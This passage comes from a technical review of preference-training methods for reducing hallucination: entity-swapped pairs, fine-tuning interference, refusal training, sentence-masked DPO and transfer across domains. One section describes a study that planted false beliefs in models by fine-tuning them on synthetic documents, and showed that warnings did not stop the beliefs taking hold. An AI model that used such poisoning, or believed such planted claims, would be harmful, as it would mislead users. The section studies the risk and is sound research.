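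On swapped pairs, a blind guess would be to prefer some names over others, whoever the question is about. Balancing the names across chosen and rejected responses blocks this guess and other cues based on names, but it leaves memorising as the main way to lower the loss on unknown facts, which could itself do harm.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on invented biographies, each with a birthplace, a university and four other facts. As the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. When they then fine-tuned it on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

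Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns, which determine where in the input the model draws information from, hardly changed. A much simpler network without attention lost stored associations in the same way, so Zucchet and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers, where models store associations.

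In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in newer models. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown ones. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

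Kaplan and colleagues then taught models facts about invented places. Learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan, but learning the same about "Loc_fcfb42" did almost no harm, even with a million such facts. A habit of guessing alone wouldn't explain this difference, because it shouldn't depend on the form of the name. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored ones about similar entities.

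Kang and colleagues measured responses to questions the model couldn't answer, not the loss of facts it knew, so this result doesn't refute theirs. Both effects could occur in the same training run. Interference is a problem for entity swaps because they need realistic names to make hard negatives. The result may not carry over, however, because Bergadena is the subject of its new fact, while Waseda is the object in the Muto pair.

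Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to reduce the fall from about 15 points to 2. Self-distillation penalizes the model for moving away from the next-token probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, saved after one pass through the known facts. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. The penalty covers every possible next token, while the DPO margin compares only the two responses, so self-distillation should also limit any shift of probability to a third university. Training only the attention layers also preserved old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

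### Less confidence in doubtful sentences

Instead of supplying a wrong name to push against, a method can lower the model's confidence in training text that may be unsupported. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, do this during SFT. They give each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, and a sentence that relies on a riskier one inherits its score. For each token in a factual claim, they add a penalty proportional to

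$$-r \log(1-p)$$

where $r$ is the sentence's risk and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token in the training text. This is the unlikelihood term that lowered BART's score in Cao and Wang's experiments, but here it applies only to selected tokens. The token must be the model's top choice, and it must remain so after the program multiplies $p$ by $1-r$ and shares the difference among the other tokens.

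Suppose the risk is 0.4 and the model gives Keio 50%, which would drop to 30%. If Waseda started at 10%, it would rise to 14%, so Keio would stay ahead and the penalty would apply. If Waseda started at 30%, it would rise to 42% and overtake Keio, so there would be no penalty. The penalty never applies to sentences with a risk of 1, because Keio would drop to zero.

PRISM's average score on three factual tests was higher than SFT's by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain for Qwen3-4B is doubtful, because the model scored below SFT at two of the four penalty strengths that Xu and colleagues tried on it. The tests also provide little evidence about stored knowledge, because two of them let the model read retrieved passages before answering and the third checks whether an answer agrees with a supplied text.

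### Training on text labelled false

Another way to use a swapped sentence is to train on it as ordinary text with a warning, such as "The following statement is false: Muto graduated from Waseda University." For a warning $\ell$ and a false sentence $f$, SFT minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\ell \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(f \mid x, \ell)$$

The second term makes the false sentence more probable after the warning, and nothing in the loss makes it less probable without the warning. The method works only if the model learns to distinguish text that follows the warning from text that doesn't.

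In a 2026 preprint, researchers tested whether models do this. They chose six plainly false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, language models wrote thousands of realistic documents, including newspaper columns and Reddit comments, that presented it as true. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on these documents and measured how often their answers treated the claims as true. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this belief rate rose from 2.5% to 92.4%.

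The rate still averaged 88.6% when the documents included warnings that the claims were false. Some warnings covered a whole document and others a single sentence, and repeating them many times didn't solve the problem. Neither did presenting the documents as fiction or as the work of an unreliable source. Specific corrections, such as a statement that Noah Lyles won the race, helped more, but the rate still averaged 39.9%.

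The false claims also affected the models' reasoning. When a user who runs the 100 metres in 12 seconds asked who would win if they raced Sheeran, the trained models predicted an easy win for Sheeran.

This is a strong reason not to fine-tune on swapped text with a "false" label. The effect would probably be weaker with a typical swap dataset, because it would contain each false claim only once or a few times. A safer version would keep the label and the false sentence as context but exclude the false words from the loss, as the experiment on injected multiplication errors did with its wrong steps.

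The result doesn't apply directly to a rejected response in DPO, because the loss lowers the probability of the Waseda sentence without needing a warning that it is false. But the risk remains if the chosen response contains the false claim. Training on "Muto didn't go to Waseda, he went to Keio" raises the probability of "Waseda" just after Muto's name. The altered passages in *Faithfulness-QA* carry a related risk, because they make Amritsar the correct answer to a question about David Soul's birthplace. A model trained on such answers might repeat them when the passage is absent.

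### Choosing pairs by what the model knows

These results are another reason to test the model before building the pairs, because the test identifies the facts it lacks as well as the wrong names it tends to produce.

Screening 20,000 facts at 170 answers per question takes 3.4 million generations. Using fewer sets of worked examples reduces that number, but Gekhman and colleagues found that more of the facts classified as unknown then turned out to be known.

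Removing unknown facts from the training data is the simplest response. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, this prevented most of the late damage and barely reduced early accuracy. Results with longer answers are less consistent. Xu and colleagues tested NOVA, which filters training examples by how familiar they are to the model. NOVA raised the factual average for both Qwen models but lowered it for Llama-3.1-8B from 71.5 to 67.2.

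Training on unknown facts can also teach a model to say "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset of half known and half unknown questions and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". After training, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The table converts these figures into shares of all test questions.

| Targets for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Refused |
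|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Wrong answers fell by about 35 points and right answers by about 7. That tradeoff is worthwhile if errors are harmful, but not if users can easily check the answers. After 50 passes, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8%, although it answered slightly fewer questions.

The refusals used in training have to be for questions the model doesn't know the answer to. In a similar experiment on TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues trained one model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions and another to give that answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions. The first model refused more often as questions became less familiar, while the second refused at about the same rate regardless of familiarity.

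In a preference pair, "I don't know where Muto studied" could be the chosen response and the model's own guess the rejected one. Unlike a name swap, this pair directly rewards refusing over answering. But if every refusal in the dataset is a chosen response, the model can lower the loss by refusing everything. The dataset should therefore include other pairs, on questions the model can answer, where the right answer is chosen and "I don't know" is rejected. The figures above come from SFT, so they don't show how well this would work with DPO.

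For longer answers, leaving out doubtful details may be better than refusing. Kang and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for each claim that a second model estimated to be correct and −3 for each it estimated to be wrong. With these rewards, making a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be judged correct. In the model's biographies, 64% of the claims were true, compared with 47% after SFT, and its answers about unfamiliar subjects became less specific. For Muto, such an answer might mention an economics degree without naming the university.

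### Checking for lost facts and needless refusals

A model can lose stored knowledge even while it answers the training questions accurately. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the model answered over 94% of both the known and the unknown training questions correctly, but its accuracy on other well-known facts dropped. To detect this loss, a dataset builder needs to test the model on a separate set of facts that it answered reliably before training.

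Measuring accuracy on held-out facts throughout training helps show how much knowledge a model loses. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary instructions, its accuracy on these facts ended only 2.6 points below where it began, but 7.4 points below the best accuracy that any of their runs reached. Comparing only the start and the end would have hidden most of the loss.

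Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model answered 1,000 held-out questions correctly before training and answers 900 of them correctly afterward. If it gets 20 of the other 100 wrong and refuses 80, it has mainly become too cautious. If it gets 90 wrong and refuses 10, the training has damaged its recall. Even then, the model may still store the facts. Sampling several answers to each missed question would show whether the right name still appears. If it does, the training may only have made another name more likely.

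## Whether the gains carry over to other domains and tasks

Users need a model to make fewer mistakes of its own, not just to spot swapped names, and often on subjects and tasks absent from the training pairs. For a model trained on pairs like the one with Keio and Waseda, the gains could carry over in five ways:

- from made-up errors to natural ones, if the model also stops misremembering universities when it writes freely
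- to new topics, if it also makes fewer mistakes about medicines or rivers
- to new tasks, if pairs taken from biographies also improve its meeting summaries
- to other kinds of error, if it also stops inventing causes or accepting false premises
- to other models, if pairs built for one model also help another

A single test often changes several of these at once, which makes a poor result hard to explain.

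### From made-up errors to natural ones

The early evidence comes from programs that check summaries rather than models that write them. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryscinski and colleagues (2019) built FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a summary sentence agrees with its article. They had no labelled examples, so they made their own from CNN and Daily Mail stories. To make a correct example, their program translates a sentence from an article into another language and back. To make an incorrect one, it negates the sentence or swaps a pronoun, number or name, taking the new name from the same article. In one of their examples, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Readers can reject this without reading the article, the same flaw as in the example that gives Muto a degree from Vitesse Arnhem.

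A survey, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), reports that FactCC improves checking somewhat, but that simulating every type of error is hard. A second survey, *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), reports that FactCC fails on summaries that reword the article heavily. This is to be expected, because every sentence in FactCC's training data is an article sentence with light changes.

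Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, concluded that the synthetic datasets of the time were poorly suited to judging the summaries that models such as BART wrote of XSum articles. Human annotations were more useful for training factual summarisers, especially when they marked which part of a summary was wrong. The synthetic data may have been less useful because of the type of errors it contained, as well as because they were artificial, since swapping entities within an article can't imitate BART's frequent addition of information from outside it.

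Synthetic errors transferred much better in a later study of answers based on retrieved text. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot arguments for and against a proposal and required it to report all of them and add none. To train an error detector, they changed the list of arguments and left the chatbot's answer alone. Removing an argument from the list made the answer's mention of it a hallucination, and adding one made the answer incomplete. As with the clean twins in *ToolHACE*, the detector can't identify the error from the answer's wording alone.

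The detector was trained on 503 examples, none containing a natural error, and tested on the chatbot's real mistakes on 35 new topics. The AUC was 0.953 for hallucinated arguments and 0.905 for omitted ones, compared with at least 0.977 and 0.986, respectively, for artificial errors. With only 70 training examples, the AUC for hallucinations was 0.789, worse than the 0.840 from counting the words that the answer and the arguments share. Adding 70 natural errors to the full training set raised the AUC for omissions to 0.956 but lowered it for hallucinations to 0.920.

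Synthetic errors can therefore be good enough to train a detector. But this detector used a far larger language model than FactCC did, and a whole missing argument is easier to detect than a wrong name. Models can do much worse when they have to detect errors in their own work, as the experiment with injected Sudoku errors showed.

### New topics

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested how far training on one subject improves factuality on others. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write several biographies each of a number of famous people, and scored them with FActScore, which measures the share of claims that a knowledge source supports. They then paired biographies of the same person that had different scores, which gave about 2,700 preference pairs for each model.

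Both models were trained with DPO and four related methods. RSO uses a different loss function from DPO, IPO aims to reduce overfitting, KTO works from the estimated usefulness of responses, and CPO approximates DPO with less memory. The table shows the range of scores across the five methods, using FActScore for biographies and FAVA, and accuracy for the other two tests.

| Test | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
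|---|---|---|---|---|
| New biographies | 82.1 | 82.9–89.2 | 86.4 | 82.8–91.9 |
| FAVA: long answers on open topics | 60.4 | 61.3–64.3 | 69.1 | 68.1–72.3 |
| FPQA: questions with a false premise | 23.0 | 34.5–44.0 | 82.9 | 47.3–85.8 |
| KUQA: short factual answers | 68.1 | 60.9–67.4 | 74.3 | 56.2–74.0 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise the out-of-domain results as minimal increases or decreases, with a maximum drop of 8.47%. That figure comes from an average over all four tests, including biographies, and accuracy on individual tests changed much more. Llama 3's accuracy on false premises fell by 17 to 36 points with four of the five methods. Llama 2's rose by at least 11 points with every method, but from a very low starting point.

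Results on the other two tests were more consistent. FAVA scores rose in nine of the ten runs, though never by more than four points, while KUQA scores fell in all ten. FAVA covers different topics from the training data but still requires long answers. KUQA requires answers of only a few words, though some of its questions are about the same sort of people as the training data, such as one about the languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child. The change of task therefore seems to have hurt performance more than the change of topic.

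#### Too little change or the wrong change

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations. In under-alignment, training hardly changes what the model does outside the training domain. In over-alignment, the model learns something unrelated to facts, such as a preference for vague praise, and applies it everywhere. To tell these apart, they took each token the trained Llama 2 wrote, gave the original model the same preceding text, and checked whether it ranked that token lower. Such shifts were about three times as common in biographies as in FAVA answers, so they concluded that under-alignment was the main problem.

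This explains why FAVA scores improved only slightly, but not the results on the other tests. Yuan and colleagues didn't report token shifts for FPQA or KUQA. A model that loses 36 points on false premises has clearly changed its behaviour. The same model could be under-aligned on FAVA and over-aligned on FPQA.

The proposed remedy, APEFT, adds preference pairs about single facts. ChatGPT splits the biographies into short statements, and the model being trained judges each one true or false several times. When its answers to a statement are mixed, a right answer becomes the chosen response and a wrong one the rejected response. This selects facts that the model partly knows, much like Gekhman and colleagues' MaybeKnown facts. APEFT added 2,063 of these pairs for each model.

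The average over the four tests rose in all ten comparisons, by between 0.1 and 9.5 points. For Llama 3, most of the gain came from false-premise questions, where accuracy with CPO rose from 59.9% to 92.4%. Answering these questions is similar to judging whether a statement is true, so much of this improvement may come from practising a similar task. Llama 3's FAVA scores fell with every method, and with DPO and RSO its average stayed below that of the untrained model.

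A control experiment supports that reading. Instead of single-fact judgments, Yuan and colleagues added pairs of right and wrong answers to trivia questions about the same famous people. This raised KUQA accuracy above the untrained model's in all ten runs, but it lowered accuracy on false premises in all ten compared with training on biographies alone. Practice at giving short answers improved short answers, and probably also taught the models to answer questions that they should have challenged. (Two sets of figures in the published results are exact copies of others, so a few entries are probably wrong.)

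As the number of biography pairs grew, Llama 2's KUQA score fell sharply, while its FAVA score soon stopped improving. Pairs with a moderate difference in factuality gave better results outside the training domain than pairs with a large difference.

#### Sentence masks and a wider range of topics

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, report much better transfer. They also rank answers that the model wrote itself, but they judge each sentence separately. If one biography names the right university and the wrong club, ordinary DPO raises or lowers the probability of both sentences together. Mask-DPO counts only the correct sentences of the chosen response and the wrong sentences of the rejected one:

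$$m_{\text{mask}} = \beta \left[ \sum_{i \in C} s(y_w^i) - \sum_{j \in E} s(y_l^j) \right]$$

Here $y_w^i$ is sentence $i$ of the chosen response, $C$ is the set of its correct sentences, and $E$ is the set of wrong sentences in the rejected response. The shift $s$ for each sentence is the change in its log-probability given everything before it.

Gu and colleagues used DPO with masks to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers to 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics, with sentences labelled by an automatic annotator called ANAH-v2. On 177 questions about other topics from the same collection, the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 judged correct rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for DPO without the masks. Because ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data, they scored the same answers with FActScore, where the gain was much smaller, from 19.4% to 25.6%.

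On biographies, which Gu and colleagues treat as out-of-domain, the model's FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, partly because it wrote less. The average number of wrong claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, which uses DPO without masks, scored 38.0% and averaged 15.9 correct claims per biography. It may have had an advantage, because its training pairs were also chosen using FActScore. Gu and colleagues don't report a biography score for unmasked DPO on their own data, so it isn't clear how much the masks contributed outside the training domain.

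They then reduced the data in two ways, by using fewer topics or by asking fewer questions about each topic.

| Share of the data | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| Two thirds | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| All | 77.5% | 77.5% |

For the same amount of data, using more topics worked better than using more questions per topic, by 4.0 points with one third of the data and 1.5 points with two thirds. These scores come from the ANAH-v2 test, so they measure the effect on new topics but not on biographies or other tasks. For entity swaps, this suggests that 3,000 pairs about 3,000 different people would work better than three pairs about each of 1,000 people.

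Gu and colleagues also split the training topics by their distance from the test topics, measured with the model's own embeddings. Training on the nearer half gave 73.4%, and training on the farther half gave 68.9%. When they measured distance with other models' embeddings, the difference was under one point. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model stores topics in something like a network, so correcting one topic also corrects nearby ones.

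To further support the claim that training changed stored knowledge, the researchers sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best. With 256 samples, the trained model scored 94.1% against the baseline's 81.0%, a lead of 13.1 points, down from 22.9 with a single sample. At least part of the improvement therefore came from making good answers more likely, not from new knowledge. A model could also raise its best score by leaving out doubtful sentences.

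#### How both results could be right

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Both found gains when a model wrote long answers about new topics, and the serious losses in Yuan and colleagues' study came on short answers and false premises, which Gu and colleagues didn't test. Gu and colleagues also used broader training data. They trained on thousands of topics and tested on biographies, while Yuan and colleagues trained on famous people and tested on other subjects. In the code experiment, training on a broad dataset also improved completions in C++ and TypeScript, which the dataset didn't include.

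Both studies also attribute weak transfer partly to preferences between whole biographies, which don't identify the mistake. Single-fact pairs and sentence masks both address this. An entity swap locates the mistake even more precisely, so it might transfer well for the same reason. This remains a guess, because neither study relies mainly on entity swaps and the rejected answers in both come from the model being trained.

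#### Swapped source documents

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues (2021) trained on swapped entities, but the swaps were in the documents that the model reads. As in *Faithfulness-QA*, the right answer changes with the document. This training discourages the model from relying on memorised answers, and Longpre and colleagues report that the model also did better on out-of-distribution questions.

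*Mitigating Knowledge Conflicts in Language Model-Driven Question Answering* (2024) lists four kinds of substitution: corpus, alias, type-swap and popularity. An alias substitution gives the same entity another name, such as Keio Gijuku for Keio University, so the model's answer shouldn't change in meaning. A type swap replaces an entity with one of a different type, which would be a flaw in a hard negative but is useful for testing whether a model reads the document.

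A follow-up, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), studied models that read many documents at once. Even when every document contained the substitute answer, the models gave the original answer in 2–15% of cases. Nearly all of this memorisation seemed to come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, which explains why changing the fine-tuning data can reduce it. Doing so makes the models more faithful to the documents but does not improve their recall.

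### New tasks

A training task can be very different from the task it is meant to improve. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) proposes SynTra, which trains a model to copy names from a list. The prompt lists random names and asks, for example, for the first five whose first name starts with E. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list is a hallucination, so a simple program can detect every hallucination.

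Jones and colleagues used two 13-billion-parameter models, Orca and Vicuna, both of which gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time before training. They trained on the correct answers to 100,000 of these prompts in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned all of the model's weights. In the other, they left the weights unchanged and trained only a short sequence of vectors added to the system message, the general instructions that precede each prompt.

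They also tried adding 50,000 ordinary reading questions as reference data, with a penalty that kept the model's outputs on these questions close to the original ones. GPT-4 then judged answers on three realistic tasks and counted an answer as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the source. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers.

| Model and training | Web search answers | Meeting summaries | Clinical reports | Average |
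|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, untrained | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Orca, all weights | 23.7 | 24.8 | 45.4 | 31.3 |
| Orca, all weights, with reference data | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Orca, system message | 9.9 | 16.2 | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| Orca, system message, with reference data | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Vicuna, untrained | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna, all weights | 51.3 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
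| Vicuna, all weights, with reference data | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |
| Vicuna, system message | 26.2 | 35.7 | 83.1 | 48.3 |
| Vicuna, system message, with reference data | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |

Fine-tuning all the weights gave the best results on the name task but often increased hallucination on other tasks. Training the system message with reference data lowered average hallucination for both models, though most of the improvement came from clinical reports. Vicuna's meeting summaries got slightly worse.

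Jones and colleagues traced part of the damage to a shortcut. Correct answers in the name task never contain a line break, so a model can learn to associate line breaks with errors. On a realistic task, it may then write "The items are:" and stop. When they fine-tuned Vicuna's weights on names alone, its clinical reports lost nearly all useful detail, and the average number of entities that also appeared in the source fell from 17.6 to 0.2. For Orca's best version, that number fell only from 17.2 to 16.9, while the number of entities that did not appear in the source fell from 9.9 to 8.0.

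This suggests that narrow data is a risk for entity-swap training too. Thousands of one-sentence pairs about universities could teach a model to write single sentences. Mixing in ordinary prompts and penalizing changes in the model's output on them should help prevent that. SynTra, which showed the most distant transfer of any of these studies, used no negative examples and only made the correct list more probable.

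F-DPO's gain on TruthfulQA is another case of improvement on a new task, though cues such as negation can raise scores on that benchmark.

### Other kinds of error

A model trained on wrong names could still be prone to errors that don't involve names. Chang and colleagues' detector showed such a gap on smaller errors, such as changing "consensus" to "unanimity" or dropping part of an argument, where its AUC was 0.851 for hallucinations and 0.756 for omissions. Counting shared words worked better for omissions, with an AUC of 0.834.

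In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against one kind of error reduces other kinds in models that describe images. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, mainly targets questions with false premises, such as one about the colour of a chair in a picture without a chair. For most of their training pairs, they added a true hint about the picture to the prompt to help the model write the chosen answer, and a false hint to lead it to write the rejected one.

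For one type of pair, called an attribute pair, GPT-5 mini instead edited a correct answer to change a detail, for example by turning the blue and white lights on some skyscrapers into red and yellow ones. These pairs are nearly entity swaps.

Khayatan and colleagues then left out one type of pair at a time while keeping the total at 20,000. Leaving out most types mainly hurt benchmarks with similar questions, but leaving out the attribute pairs hurt every benchmark. Another set of pairs used the same questions but with wrong answers that the model wrote after a false hint, and leaving those out hurt less. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that edited negatives transfer more widely than answers the model wrote itself. But the hinted answers typically denied that an object was present, while the edited ones accepted the object and got a detail wrong. The wider transfer could come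 from that difference rather than from who wrote the answers.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B to reject false premises also made it reject some true ones. On CP-Bench, which tests both, the share of false premises it rejected rose from 0.5% to 71.2%, but the share of true premises it accepted fell from 100% to 75.5%. A text model trained to reject incorrect names could similarly start to reject correct ones, and a test made up only of false statements would not detect this.

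### Other models

Pairs built around one model's mistakes may not suit another model. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA on pairs made for Qwen2-VL-7B, and Qwen on pairs made for LLaVA. Both models improved over their untrained versions, but pairs made for a model generally suited it best. LLaVA's pairs did less to help Qwen reject false premises, though they left its object recognition largely intact. Qwen's pairs made LLaVA much better at rejecting false premises but worse at recognising objects. GPT-5 mini supplied the attribute negatives for both models, so this wasn't a pure test of whether pairs based on one model's mistakes help another.

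Gu and colleagues found a larger drop with text. Llama scored 77.5% on their test after training on its own answers, but 59.4% when both the chosen and the rejected answers came from InternLM2-7B, another model of similar size. Without this training, it scored 49.2%, so the other model's answers gave about a third of the benefit.

Showing the writer a reference document did more harm than changing the writer. In another run, Llama wrote the chosen answers with a reference document in the prompt and the rejected answers without one. The chosen answers should have been more accurate, yet the trained model scored only 39.4%. It also wrote 2,224 sentences on the test, up from 937 before training. The likely reason is that the chosen answers contained details the model couldn't have recalled, so training rewarded it for adding details whether or not it knew them. Entity swaps avoid this problem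 in the preference term, because both versions are equally detailed, but not in a supervised term.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the type of negative each study used and how far its results carried over.

| Study | Negative type | Training domain | Test domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryscinski and colleagues | Swaps and negations | News sentences | Model-written summaries | Some gain, but weak on heavily reworded summaries |
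| Goyal and Durrett | Existing synthetic errors | Summarisation data | Natural errors on XSum | Poor fit, with human annotations more useful |
| Chang and colleagues | Changed lists of arguments | Answers on 37 debate topics | Natural errors on 35 other topics | AUC of 0.953 for hallucinations and 0.905 for omissions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Model's own answers | Biographies | Long answers, false premises, short answers | Long answers slightly better, false premises mixed, short answers worse |
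| Gu and colleagues | Model's own wrong sentences | 2,682 topics | Biographies | FActScore up from 30.3% to 39.4%, with fewer correct claims |
| Longpre and colleagues | Swapped documents, no rejected answer | Questions with passages | Out-of-distribution questions | Less memorisation and better generalisation |
| Jones and colleagues | None | Lists of names | Search, meetings, clinical reports | Best average down from 25.8% to 18.3% for Orca, but worse with full fine-tuning |
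| Khayatan and colleagues | Hinted answers and edited details | Generated images | Other benchmarks, other model | Edited details helped most widely, and pairs partly transferred between models |

None of these studies trains a text generator to avoid entity-swapped answers and then measures its natural errors in another domain. The studies also use different models, correct text and losses, so comparing their results can't show which negatives work best.

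### The missing experiment

A direct comparison would train the same model in three separate runs, using questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, because these supply a correct and an incorrect answer in the model's own words. The correct answer would be the chosen response in every run. In the first run, the negative would be a copy of that answer in which a program had swapped the name. In the second, it would be the model's own incorrect answer. The third run would train on the correct answer alone.

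All three runs would use the same supervised loss on the correct answers, and the first two would add the same preference term. Each run would need to be tuned separately. A further run with unrelated text as the rejected response would show whether that response needs to contain a plausible error. Putting the model's own wrong name into the correct answer would also help separate the effect of the name from the effect of the wording around it.

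The training questions might cover people and places, and the tests might cover medicine, law and history, as well as people who weren't in the training questions. The tests should measure how many errors the model makes when it writes freely, in short and long answers, rather than how well it spots swaps. They should also count correct claims and refusals, so that a model can't score well just by saying less. The test questions should include true premises as well as false ones.

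If accuracy is around 60%, a test would need about 4,800 questions for a two-point difference between two runs to be twice its standard error. Confirming a difference as small as ORPO's 0.7-point lead over SFT in the code experiment would take about 39,000. Asking every model the same questions would reduce these numbers, but each run would still need repeating with different random seeds, because two runs with identical data can differ by a point or so.
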